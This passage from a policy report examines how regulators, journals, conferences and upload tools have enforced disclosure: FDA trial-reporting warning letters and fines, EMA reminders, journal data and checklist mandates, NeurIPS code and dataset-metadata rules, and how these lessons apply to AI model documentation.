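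In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the EMA says it shares responsibility for compliance and quality in the new register with the European Commission and the member states, which supervise the trials. The agency plans to make sponsors submit results in a structured numerical format, but Bruckner reports that it has not set a date or said whether anyone will check the numbers.

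## Did enforcing the trial-reporting law change behaviour?

Enforcement has worked on the few sponsors the FDA has formally warned, but it has probably done little to change sponsors' behaviour in general. About nine in ten early recipients of a warning letter supplied the missing information, typically within about three weeks. However, the FDA sent only 232 of these letters between 2013 and April 2026, while thousands of trials were overdue, and it had fined no one by then.

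### From warning letter to fine

The FDA first sends the sponsor a letter, usually called a Pre-Notice (short for Preliminary Notice of Noncompliance), telling it that information appears to be missing and giving it 30 days to respond. Staff then review the case. If they conclude that the sponsor broke the law, the FDA must issue a Notice of Noncompliance, a formal finding that it publishes. The sponsor then has another 30 days to correct the violation before daily fines can begin.

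The FDA's typical first step is a letter like the one it sent to the Canadian drug company Duchesnay in March 2026. Staff had found no results for a trial that tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's submission system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission, so legally it had submitted nothing. The FDA asked the company to submit any results that were due or explain why it believed it had complied, and to check its other trials.

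The law allows a total fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues more than 30 days after a Notice. Inflation had raised the daily maximum to $15,107 by 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A sponsor who posted results 100 days after a Notice could therefore owe more than $1 million for the last 70 days. The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

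On paper a sponsor could face daily fines within a few months of the first letter, but the FDA has moved much more slowly than that. The dates below come from two public lists, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on Notices and fines and the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*:

| Recipient | Pre-Notice | Notice | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 months |
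| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 months |
| Andrey Petrikovets | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 months |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 months |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 months |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 months |

The FDA lists an eighth Notice, to the physician Gina Mantia-Smaldone, without a date.

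Acceleron submitted the results of a cancer drug trial almost three years late without incurring daily fines. The trial reached primary completion in June 2017, so the results were due in June 2018. The company missed that deadline and ignored the Pre-Notice sent two years later. It submitted the results within a day of receiving the Notice, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Notice Threatens Second Sponsor with Heavy Fines*.

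### How often the FDA has used its powers

The FDA barely enforced the law in its first decade. The agency lists about 150 recipients of Pre-Notices up to March 2024, and only 15 of those letters date from before 2020. It sent 14 of them in 2013 and 2014, and just one between 2015 and 2019, when the Final Rule took effect and the first trial results under it came due.

The FDA began sending Pre-Notices of Noncompliance regularly in 2020. By late April 2026 it had sent 232 of them and eight Notices of Noncompliance, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The Center Square reported that month that none had led to a fine, and the FDA's table still showed no fines in July.

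In its largest effort so far, the FDA sent messages on 30 March 2026 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and were less formal than Pre-Notices or Notices. They went to over nine times as many recipients in one day as the number of Pre-Notices the FDA had sent in 13 years. The 3,000 trials include some whose sponsors had submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality check.

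In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and a second company, Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay's letter was probably a formal Notice, because the company had already received what amounted to a Pre-Notice in March. The gap between the two would then be about seven months, shorter than any in the table. The type of letter Addex received is less clear. If both companies received Notices, the total number of Notices would be at least ten.

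The campaign may not continue in the same form. Marty Makary, commissioner when the messages went out, no longer leads the agency, and Sara Brenner is its acting head (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

### The odds of a warning

A sponsor with an overdue trial has had little reason to fear enforcement. The yearly chance of a formal warning is roughly:

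chance of a Pre-Notice = Pre-Notices sent per year ÷ overdue trials

The FDA sent an average of about 18 Pre-Notices a year from 2013 to April 2026. With about 3,000 overdue trials, the yearly chance is 18 ÷ 3,000, or 0.6%. The average hides the quiet years, though. Since 2020 the FDA has sent about 34 a year, which nearly doubles the chance:

| Pre-Notices per year | Overdue trials | Yearly chance |
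|---|---|---|
| 18 (average since 2013) | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| 34 (average since 2020) | 3,000 | 1.1% |
| 34 | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| 250 (proposed by campaigners) | 3,000 | 8.3% |

*Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of covered trials with missing results at over 4,000. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues work with Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group.

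These estimates assume that every overdue trial is equally likely to attract a letter, that the number of overdue trials stays about the same, and that each letter concerns one trial. In fact, the roughly 150 letters on the FDA's list cover about 190 trials, which would raise the 1.1% to about 1.5%. Some overdue trials are also probably more likely to attract a letter than others, since the FDA says it concentrates on certain trials and on sponsors who often break the rules. A sponsor outside those groups would have faced even lower odds of getting a letter.

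A warning also costs very little by itself. The expected fine depends on three probabilities:

expected fine = chance of a Pre-Notice × chance that a Notice follows × chance that a fine follows × size of the fine

The third probability has been zero so far, and so has the expected fine. About 4% of the Pre-Notices sent since 2020 have led to a Notice. If the FDA fined every recipient of a Notice $100,000, the expected fine would be 1.1% × 4% × $100,000, or just over $40 a year for each overdue trial. Preparing the results almost certainly costs more than that.

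A sponsor could avoid even the daily fines by waiting for the Notice and then submitting results within 30 days, as Acceleron did. Larger daily fines would not remove the incentive to wait, because sponsors could still avoid them in the same way. To remove that incentive, the FDA would have to fine sponsors for having been late, which the law already permits up to the smaller limit, or send letters to many more late sponsors.

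This calculation is only useful if sponsors weigh the risk, and many probably don't. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, say that most failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who should report. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that some companies don't know about the duty and think mainly about publishing in a journal. Lawyers who represent sponsors have a reason to describe them kindly, but if they are right, reminding many sponsors of the duty would help more than threatening them.

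### Did the letters work?

The best evidence on Pre-Notices comes from Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and colleagues, who used freedom of information requests to obtain 58 letters sent between 2013 and April 2021. All but one concerned missing trial information. Sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit it, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021). CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* reports that about 90% of recipients complied promptly.

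Ramachandran and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. But many of the trials were long overdue, and so many sponsors are unlikely to have reported within about three weeks of a letter by coincidence.

Curtin and colleagues also cite a figure of over 90%, from an earlier UAEM study of 57 Pre-Notices over the same period. The two samples must be almost identical, because the FDA's list has only 58 letters up to April 2021. The UAEM figure is therefore not independent confirmation.

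In a separate analysis of 32 cases, Curtin and colleagues found that sponsors responded faster when the FDA sent the Pre-Notice sooner. Prompt letters may work better, perhaps because the staff who ran the trial are still there. Or the FDA may have written sooner about simple cases, which were easier for sponsors to fix. They also found that sponsors responded faster to Notices than to Pre-Notices, but the FDA had issued only a handful of Notices. One recipient, Accuitis, had made no visible move to comply when CenterWatch reported on its Notice, though the FDA later said that the first five cases had all been resolved.

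### Were the recipients typical?

The early recipients were probably more responsive than the average sponsor of an overdue trial. About 70% of those on the FDA's list to March 2024 are companies, many of them small drug developers. A company that needs the FDA to approve its product has more reason to answer the agency's letters than a university researcher who has moved on to another project. Universities also miss the reporting deadline more often than companies do.

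Government bodies also have a poor reporting record, but none of the 58 early letters went to a federal agency, even though the NIH sponsors many trials.

The FDA also checks that a trial is covered by the law before it sends a Pre-Notice, so recipients can't easily argue that they don't have to report. Among the thousands of other overdue trials, some are probably exempt and others have no sponsor left to report them. The FDA closes cases involving defunct companies without getting results.

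The agency's choices are otherwise hard to explain. Ramachandran told Craven there was no "rhyme or reason" to them. Curtin and colleagues thought most cases broadly followed the FDA's risk-based approach, but that only 22% of the Pre-Notices closely met its criteria. One of the first Notices concerned a 36-person trial of a treatment for acne rosacea, a skin condition.

If the FDA sent thousands of Pre-Notices, the response rate would probably fall below 90%, but even a 45% rate would bring in well over a thousand missing results.

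### A randomised trial of reminders

A randomised trial gives a more cautious estimate of the effect of a simple reminder. In *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) studied 379 completed trials without posted results. They emailed the responsible parties for 190 randomly chosen trials about the legal requirement and did not email those for the other 189.

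| Time after the emails | Results posted, emailed group | Results posted, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 of 190 (19%) | 24 of 189 (13%) |
| 6 months | 46 of 190 (24%) | 27 of 189 (14%) |

The difference at three months could have been due to chance, but by six months the emailed group was 1.7 times as likely to have posted results (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.6). The emails led to about ten more sets of results for every 100 trials, a worthwhile gain for so little effort, though three-quarters of the recipients still hadn't posted anything.

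Half of the early Pre-Notice recipients responded within about three weeks, a far higher share than in either group here. The difference is probably partly because the emails came from academic researchers, who had no power to punish anyone. The FDA also chose its cases individually, while the researchers wrote to a broader group.

The March 2026 messages fall between the researchers' emails and Pre-Notices, because they came from the regulator but were sent in bulk and without a formal accusation. They would yield about 300 extra results from 3,000 trials within six months if they worked only as well as the researchers' emails, and most of the missing results if they worked as well as Pre-Notices.

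The effect of the FDA's messages to sponsors is still unclear. The FDA's figure of 29.6% of covered trials without results comes from the announcement of the campaign, so it is only a baseline. A lower figure later would not prove that the messages worked, because sponsors post some late results every month without prompting. The FDA could have learned more by writing to a random half of the sponsors first and the rest six months later.

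### Grants, a court ruling and Europe's reminders

The NIH can withhold further funding from a grant recipient that fails to report a trial, and universities value that funding more than the FDA's goodwill. Unlike a fine, withholding funding needs no separate penalty proceeding at the FDA, and a large university may have many grants at stake.

The NIH has relied mainly on warnings. In August 2022 a government audit concluded that the agency had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied with the reporting rules. The NIH has since promised more communication and, if needed, enforcement, and has sent grant recipients over 300 letters of potential noncompliance, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Its account of federal enforcement mentions no grant that the NIH withheld. Ramachandran and colleagues recommended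 that the agency warn recipients explicitly that their future funding was at risk.

Courts have had more influence on who must report than on whether the FDA acts. Since the New York case *Seife v. HHS*, the FDA has accepted that a trial from before the Final Rule is exempt only if the product remains unapproved. The 2019 and 2021 audits counted trials due under the Final Rule, so they can't show whether sponsors responded to the ruling by posting older results. The FDA still decides whether to enforce the law. In 2024 it cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a Supreme Court case under which courts generally leave enforcement decisions to the agency.

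The EMA is trying to reach sponsors earlier. In July 2026, a month after 20 health groups sent it their open letter, it announced a series of measures, and by November it had begun to carry them out (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). It now emails sponsors when their results fall due and gives national regulators lists of overdue trials in their countries, according to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*. It also plans to publish reporting rates in its quarterly reports by the end of 2026.

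An email on the due date should help sponsors who have forgotten to report their results, whereas the FDA has usually written to them long after the deadline. The EMA is also considering measures that it says raised reporting on its older register. But Europe has imposed no sanctions for missing results on the new register, and the EMA has not yet adopted a system for checking the quality of what sponsors submit. More reminders could therefore bring in more PDFs without usable results, like those campaigners found in the first audit.

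### Reporting staff at universities

Universities have responded to the reporting rules by hiring people and writing policies, though from a very low base. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* followed up Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' survey of 2016–17 by contacting the same 249 academic organisations in 2023. Of these, 162 replied:

| | 2016–17 | 2023 |
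|---|---|---|
| Has a policy on registering trials | 43% | 74% |
| Has a policy on reporting results | 35% | 68% |
| Median staff for both tasks, in full-time posts | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The typical organisation assigned about three hours of one person's week to registration and reporting in 2016–17, and about half the week by 2023. The increase may be smaller across all universities, because those that had done nothing since the first survey had less reason to answer the second. All of the country's officially designated cancer centres replied, and they had more staff and more policies than the others.

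Staffing still depends heavily on an organisation's size. Organisations with more than 1,000 registered studies had a median of one full-time post, while those with fewer than 100 had a median of 0.05. Only 28% of the smaller organisations had an electronic system for tracking compliance, compared with 81.5% of the larger ones. This fits the reporting record, in which sponsors with few trials did worst.

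Two universities credit new staff with improving their reporting. The Medical University of South Carolina reported a 98% increase in compliance in the year after it hired a full-time administrator and changed its procedures. Johns Hopkins reported a significant improvement after it hired three people and adopted a formal policy. As the survey describes them, neither result had a comparison group, and universities that hire staff and see no improvement are less likely to write about it.

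Federal enforcement may have contributed to this investment even without a fine. Administrators use new Pre-Notices and the yearly increase in the maximum fine to remind researchers of the risks. More than half of the surveyed organisations could also penalise their own researchers for failing to register or report a trial, and a researcher is much more likely to hear from one of their organisation's administrators than from the FDA.

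Better staffing did not quickly improve reporting nationally. The share of trials reported on time was flat between 2019 and 2021, though much of the hiring may have come later.

### Should the FDA have been tougher?

UAEM petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year until compliance materially improved, issue Notices more readily, and fine sponsors who still refused to report. The FDA (2024) rejected all three requests but agreed to publish its Pre-Notices, which it had begun doing in December 2023.

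It argued mainly that enforcement takes staff away from work that may protect patients more directly, such as reviewing inspections of drug trials. It said that no algorithm could reliably identify the trials covered by the law, so staff had to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must also prove the violation and find witnesses, and it may have to go through a hearing and two rounds of appeal.

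The FDA added that missing registry results matter less for approved products, because doctors can read the product's label and the agency's published reviews. It therefore focuses partly on unapproved products that address a serious public health need, and on trials involving vulnerable people such as children. UAEM would rather the FDA started with approved products already in wide use, where missing results could affect the most patients.

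The agency also pointed to more than 430 inspections since 2017, which had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of missing results unless inspected sponsors are unusual or tend to fix problems as soon as an inspector raises them.

Most early recipients of the FDA's warnings complied without a Notice, let alone a hearing. The FDA is right that fines are slow and expensive to impose, but that is a weak reason to send so few warnings. Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that the agency use the registry's list of problem records to find likely violations, and add clear dates for further action to its letters. The FDA could still give priority to the trials that matter most to patients.

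The March 2026 campaign further weakened the FDA's case by showing that it could identify and contact more than 2,200 sponsors at once. A message needs less legal certainty than a formal finding, so the agency could send one to every sponsor near the deadline and manually check only those who don't respond. Regulators would face a similar problem with an AI documentation law that covered only models above a certain size or level of risk, because they might need a developer's private records to tell which models those were.

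## Do journal and conference requirements improve disclosure?

Journals and conferences can raise disclosure a great deal when authors must produce something an editor can check before accepting the paper. Unchecked requirements have done much less. In a randomised trial at one journal, asking authors to complete a reporting checklist improved reporting on only one of 38 items.

An editor has some advantages over a regulator like the FDA. Researchers need publications for jobs and grants, and an editor can refuse to publish without proving a violation or holding a hearing. Editors also make their demands while researchers are still working on the paper, so the researchers usually still have the data and remember what they did.

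### The 2005 rule on trial registration

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to new trials from 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the American registry before and after the deadline. It grew from 13,153 studies to 22,714 in under five months, a rise of 73%, and new registrations peaked in the weeks around 13 September. Among trials that tested a treatment, universities and foundations changed most:

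| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Part of the increase may have been late compliance with an older US law that already required companies to register some trials. But that law covered only trials under a particular type of FDA application, and companies' registrations outside that group rose from 77 to 1,348. About half of the new trials from universities and foundations took place outside the United States. The journals' rule is the most likely explanation for both.

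Some of the surge was a backlog of trials already in progress. Japan's registry also had a peak around September 2005, but registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. The American registry kept growing, and by April 2007 it held over 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*. The committee could bind only its 12 member journals, but many others adopted the rule, which left authors with fewer places to publish an unregistered trial.

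Registration did not guarantee a useful record. According to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, the committee had said that its journals would treat a registration as inadequate if fields were missing or uninformative. Yet companies left the primary outcome (the main measurement) blank for 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between the two dates. The registry did not require this field, and Pfizer completed it for 221 of 224 trials while Novartis did so for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also read 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies, and only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it. An entry as vague as "clinical response" lets a company decide later what counts as a response.

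Companies did improve their entries in another field, the name of the treatment. In May, Merck had used a vague term such as "investigational drug" for 120 of its 132 trials. By October, it did so for one of 184. The law required an entry in this field but not an informative one, so the registry's staff had little power to insist on a name. Merck may have changed its entries because of the journals' rule, but it was also under public pressure over safety problems with its painkiller Vioxx.

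### Rules on sharing data

Data take more work to share and check than a registration number, which an editor can check in a minute. Journal policies on sharing data range from no mention to a strict condition of publication. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, compared these policies by looking for the data behind papers in 12 biology journals. All the papers used the same genetics program, so their data were similar and easy to post.

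| Journal's policy | Papers | Data found online |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 88 | 3 (3%) |
| Recommends posting data | 89 | 10 (11%) |
| Requires posting data | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Requires posting data and a statement in the paper saying where they are | 35 | 34 (97%) |

In the study, the odds of finding data were 974 times as high under the strictest policy as under no policy, but the share of papers with data was only about 28 times as high. The first figure is so much larger because odds compare papers that have data with papers that don't (34 to 1 under the strictest policy, 3 to 85 under none).

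Merely recommending that authors post their data made no statistically clear difference. *PLOS ONE*'s recommendation was over 1,000 words long, but only 6 of its 51 papers had data online. When Vines and colleagues emailed authors at two of the journals that only recommended sharing, 34 of 57 sent their data within three weeks, so most had been willing to share but had not got round to posting the files.

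The journals with mandates were also more prestigious, which might have attracted more careful authors. But in 2010, before the mandates, none of 27 comparable papers in three of those four journals had data online. Afterwards 13 of 23 did, so the mandate itself probably mattered. The benefit of adding a statement is less certain, because the evidence comes from only two journals, and one of them, *Molecular Ecology*, supplied 28 of the 35 papers. Vines worked in that journal's editorial office, and its staff may have pressed authors harder than other journals did. Still, a statement makes that easier, because an editor can see at once whether it is missing and can follow the link.

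Vines and colleagues looked only for the existence of data. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, opened the files. They studied 591 articles in the psychology journal *Cognition*, which began requiring authors to share data in March 2015:

| | Submitted before the policy | Submitted after it |
|---|---|---|
| Article says data are available | 104 of 417 (25%) | 136 of 174 (78%) |
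| Data are accessible, complete and understandable | 23 of 417 (6%) | 85 of 174 (49%) |

The policy coincided with a large improvement, but about half of the later articles still lacked usable data. Some links labelled "supplementary data" led to research materials that contained no data. More than a fifth of the later articles had no statement about data availability, although the editors could recall no author asking for an exemption. Hardwicke and colleagues concluded that the journal had not enforced the policy consistently. But compliance was improving, and by the end of the study nearly every new article had a statement.

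Data sharing at *Cognition* was already increasing before 2015, and a new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time as the policy. After accounting for the earlier trend, the researchers estimated that an article submitted just after the change was about 1.5 times as likely to have a statement as one submitted just before. Scientists who favoured openness may also have started submitting more work to the journal.

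Papers with usable data can still report numbers that other researchers can't reproduce. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce 1,324 numbers from 35 articles with usable data. They reproduced every number they checked in 22 articles, but needed the authors' help for half of those. In the other 13, at least one number was still off by 10% or more, or the researchers could not work out how the authors had calculated it. None of the errors clearly undermined an article's conclusions. The most common cause of these problems was an incomplete description of the analysis, and the journal had not required authors to share their code. Test scores on model cards have the same problem, since few developers explain how they ran the test.

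### Two checklists for animal research

A checklist takes a journal less work than inspecting data files, because authors themselves confirm that the paper contains certain information, often giving the page number. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh evaluated two such checklists for animal experiments and got very different results.

The first was a randomised trial at *PLOS ONE*, described in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). The journal split 1,689 manuscripts between its usual process and a new one. In the new process, it told authors that their paper could not advance until they had completed a checklist based on ARRIVE, a widely endorsed set of guidelines for reporting animal research. If authors hadn't completed it after two requests, the journal let the paper through anyway. Nobody compared the completed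 checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, editors and reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each came from. No paper in either group met all the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it. The only clear improvement was in reporting how the animals were kept, such as their food, lighting and temperature, which 74% of papers did with the checklist and 52% without it. Authors can usually add these details without admitting to a weakness in the experiment.

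About 91% of accepted papers in the checklist group came with a completed checklist, so an auditor who counted checklists would have judged the requirement a success.

The second study, *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), was not randomized. From May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals required authors to complete a checklist when revising a paper. The researchers compared articles from before and after the change and matched them with similar articles from other publishers.

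Both studies measured how many papers reported four things that help readers judge an animal experiment: random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals got the treatment), the choice of sample size, and any animals left out of the analysis.

| Animal studies reporting all four | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE*, randomised | 5 of 340 (1.5%) | 3 of 332 (0.9%) |
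| *Nature* journals, before and after | 0 of 203 | 31 of 189 (16.4%) |

At the other publishers, one article in each period reported all four items. The 16.4% is low partly because it counts only papers that reported all four. Three of the items each appeared in more than 60% of the later *Nature* articles, up from 10% or less in the earlier ones.

Other researchers have found similar improvements at *Nature*. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no checklist, and found that reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much at *Nature*. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score papers on such items, and found that *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points within a few years of the checklist's introduction. *PNAS*,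 which published reports calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

The editors' involvement is the most obvious explanation for the different results. *PLOS ONE* sent its request at submission and ignored the answers. The *Nature* journals sent theirs during revision, when authors could expect to be published if they cooperated, and put considerable effort into working with those authors. But the Edinburgh researchers never saw the completed *Nature* checklists, so they couldn't tell how strictly editors enforced them. Editors and reviewers may also have started paying more attention to reporting for other reasons. The comparison therefore suggests that checking authors' answers helps, but doesn't prove that it caused the difference.

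The *Nature* checklist changed what authors disclosed more than how they ran experiments. Of 184 later articles for which blinding was relevant, 42 said the researchers had used it and 73 said they had not. Those 73 count as successes for disclosure because readers learn about the weakness. A model card that says "we did not test this model for bias" would be useful in the same way, and writing that sentence takes far less work than running the test.

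Checking also takes time, and checkers can disagree. Trained volunteers took 17 months to score and reconcile fewer than 900 articles for the *Nature* study, and on some questions they agreed no more often than chance. An editor can't fairly reject a paper over an item that two trained readers interpret differently. At *PLOS ONE*, even the request alone, with no checking, added about three days to the median time a paper spent in the editorial office.

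### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which review and reject papers as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a code policy in 2019. It expected researchers with accepted papers to supply code for experiments with new algorithms, but did not require it.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74.4% of accepted NeurIPS papers had code by the deadline for final versions, up from less than half the year before. Many industry authors who had not supplied code at submission did so by that deadline. The increase is surprisingly large for a voluntary policy, given how little recommendations did at biology journals. Part of it was probably a wider trend, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in the same year after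 telling authors that reviewers would take code into account. NeurIPS authors also had to declare on a checklist whether they had supplied code, so they could not overlook the policy. Machine-learning researchers may also gain more from sharing code than biologists do from sharing data, because other people build on the code and cite the paper.

The declarations weren't entirely reliable. Reviewers confirmed that code was present for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had included it. They may have missed code in some of the others, since they looked at the code in fewer than half of the cases where they reported that it existed.

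Other answers on the 2019 checklist also look doubtful. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful. Pineau and colleagues, who helped run the programme, said they had no conclusive evidence that it had improved the papers and listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question.

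In 2020 NeurIPS extended its requirements beyond methods by making authors include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. However, the organisers said they would not reject a paper over the statement alone, and researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. A short, general paragraph was therefore enough. The next year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with questions about harms in its checklist.

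NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their decision, so whether a careless answer is penalized depends on whether a reviewer notices it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that such a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented their results could complete it as easily as an honest author.

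AI could reduce the work of checking, although an assistant that reads only the paper can't tell whether the code works. At NeurIPS in 2024, organisers tested an assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Sample feedback in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes a sensible request to say exactly where readers could find the code, but also a suggestion that the authors show that an independent group had reproduced their work, which goes well beyond the checklist question.

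*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more recent system that goes further. Authors declare for each figure and table whether their code will reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then examines the code, runs it where feasible and compares the output with the paper. It drafts queries to the authors about any problems so they can fix or explain them. This process is much closer to what the *Cognition* researchers did by hand than to a conventional checklist.

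### Documentation for new datasets

NeurIPS applies its strictest documentation rules to papers in its datasets and benchmarks track, launched in 2021. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that the track has required authors to specify a valid licence since 2022 and to supply machine-readable metadata in a standard format called Croissant since 2025. The paper argues that these rules still mostly produce descriptions, which give reviewers little help in judging a dataset's quality.

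Most authors complied with the metadata rule in its first year. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) could retrieve Croissant metadata for 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 track, or 86%. Of the 425 papers with a public address for a dataset, 423 had metadata (99.5%), compared with three of the 72 papers without one. On Hugging Face as a whole, where documentation is voluntary, only 71% of datasets have even a README file.

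The two figures are not a fair test of the rule, because researchers submitting to NeurIPS would probably document their data better than the average uploader even without it. The 99.5% figure also measures only whether the metadata is present. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate Croissant metadata automatically when someone uploads a dataset, so an author could comply without describing anything. Al Attrach and colleagues found that these automatic files sometimes mislabelled data types or left the dataset's structure empty.

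The rule was hardest on people who could not upload their data to a public site, such as researchers working with medical records. In surveys after NeurIPS accepted papers for the 2025 track, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating the metadata (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026, *CroissantMiner*).

For 2026, NeurIPS began requiring "Responsible AI" metadata, such as how people collected and labelled the data and what its limitations are. Software can't work these out from the files, so authors have to describe them. A study by Arda and colleagues gives some idea of how much of this information papers already contain. They searched 602 papers about datasets, mostly popular ones on Hugging Face, for information that would fill 30 Croissant fields. The average paper had enough for 19 of them. More than 90% discussed the dataset's limitations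 and intended uses, but fewer than a quarter said when the data had been collected or how the creators had handled missing values.

Those papers came from many venues, so the percentages don't measure the effect of NeurIPS's rule. They are also approximate, because an AI model extracted the information for 500 of the papers without human review. But they are very different from the results of Kapitsaki's audit of popular dataset cards, in which only about 7% of cards had a section on bias and limitations. Researchers seem to describe a dataset's limitations in the paper and then leave them off the card. For these datasets, a conference could improve the card just by requiring authors to copy the limitations over from the paper.

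### Work that no editor sees

Most uploads to public hubs have no accompanying paper, so no editor can ask for documentation. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, according to Arda and colleagues, or roughly 384,000 in a year. The NeurIPS datasets track had 497 papers, about one for every 770 new datasets. Other conferences and journals also publish dataset papers, but together they would need to publish hundreds of times as many as NeurIPS to cover the hub.

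Large AI companies also don't need journals or conferences to publish their documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish system cards themselves, and a conference that rejected one would not delay the model's release. Similarly, a company with disappointing clinical trial results may not want to publish them at all. The 2005 rule gave sponsors a reason to register trials they might later want to publish, but no reason to post results once they had decided not to publish.

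Authors could avoid a strict journal by publishing elsewhere, but the evidence suggests that few do so when the journal is prestigious. *Cognition* published more articles after its data policy than before, and submissions to NeurIPS rose by nearly 40% in the year it introduced its code policy and made its checklist compulsory. A less prestigious journal might lose more authors, as Vines and colleagues point out. The medical editors reduced this risk by acting together.

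Editors also lose most of their power once they accept a paper. This is less of a problem for a finished dataset or a completed experiment, which authors can deposit once and leave alone, than for an AI model. The developer may retrain the model, change its licence or discover a new weakness months after the paper appears, when the conference can no longer withhold acceptance to require an update.

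## How much do templates, required fields and automatic tools achieve?

Required fields and automatically filled fields nearly always contain something, while optional fields are often empty. Most of the improvement is in recording simple facts, such as a title, a version number or a licence. There is little evidence that any template or tool has led developers to write more about a model's weaknesses.

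Upload software reaches far more people than a journal editor can, because it handles every model and dataset on a hub, with or without a paper. It also acts just when developers want to get their files online. It can easily detect an empty field, but it usually can't verify that an answer is true.

### Four designs

| Design | What the uploader has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Optional template | Find it and write the text | The uploader ignores it or leaves headings with nothing beneath them |
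| Menu or prompt at upload | Pick an option or skip the question | The uploader skips it or picks a familiar option without reading it |
| Required field | Enter something before the upload can go ahead | The uploader enters "unknown" or anything else the software accepts |
| Automatic field | Nothing | The entry is trivial, wrong or something nobody chose |

The company uploading triage-mini, the invented model that sorts patients' messages, sees a template's licence heading only if it opens the template. A menu shows the company a list of licences during the upload, but it can move on without picking one. A mandatory field stops the upload until the company picks a licence, and an impatient employee may take the first on the list. If software fills in the field, the model gets a licence that nobody at the company chose.

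### Mandatory and optional fields in research repositories

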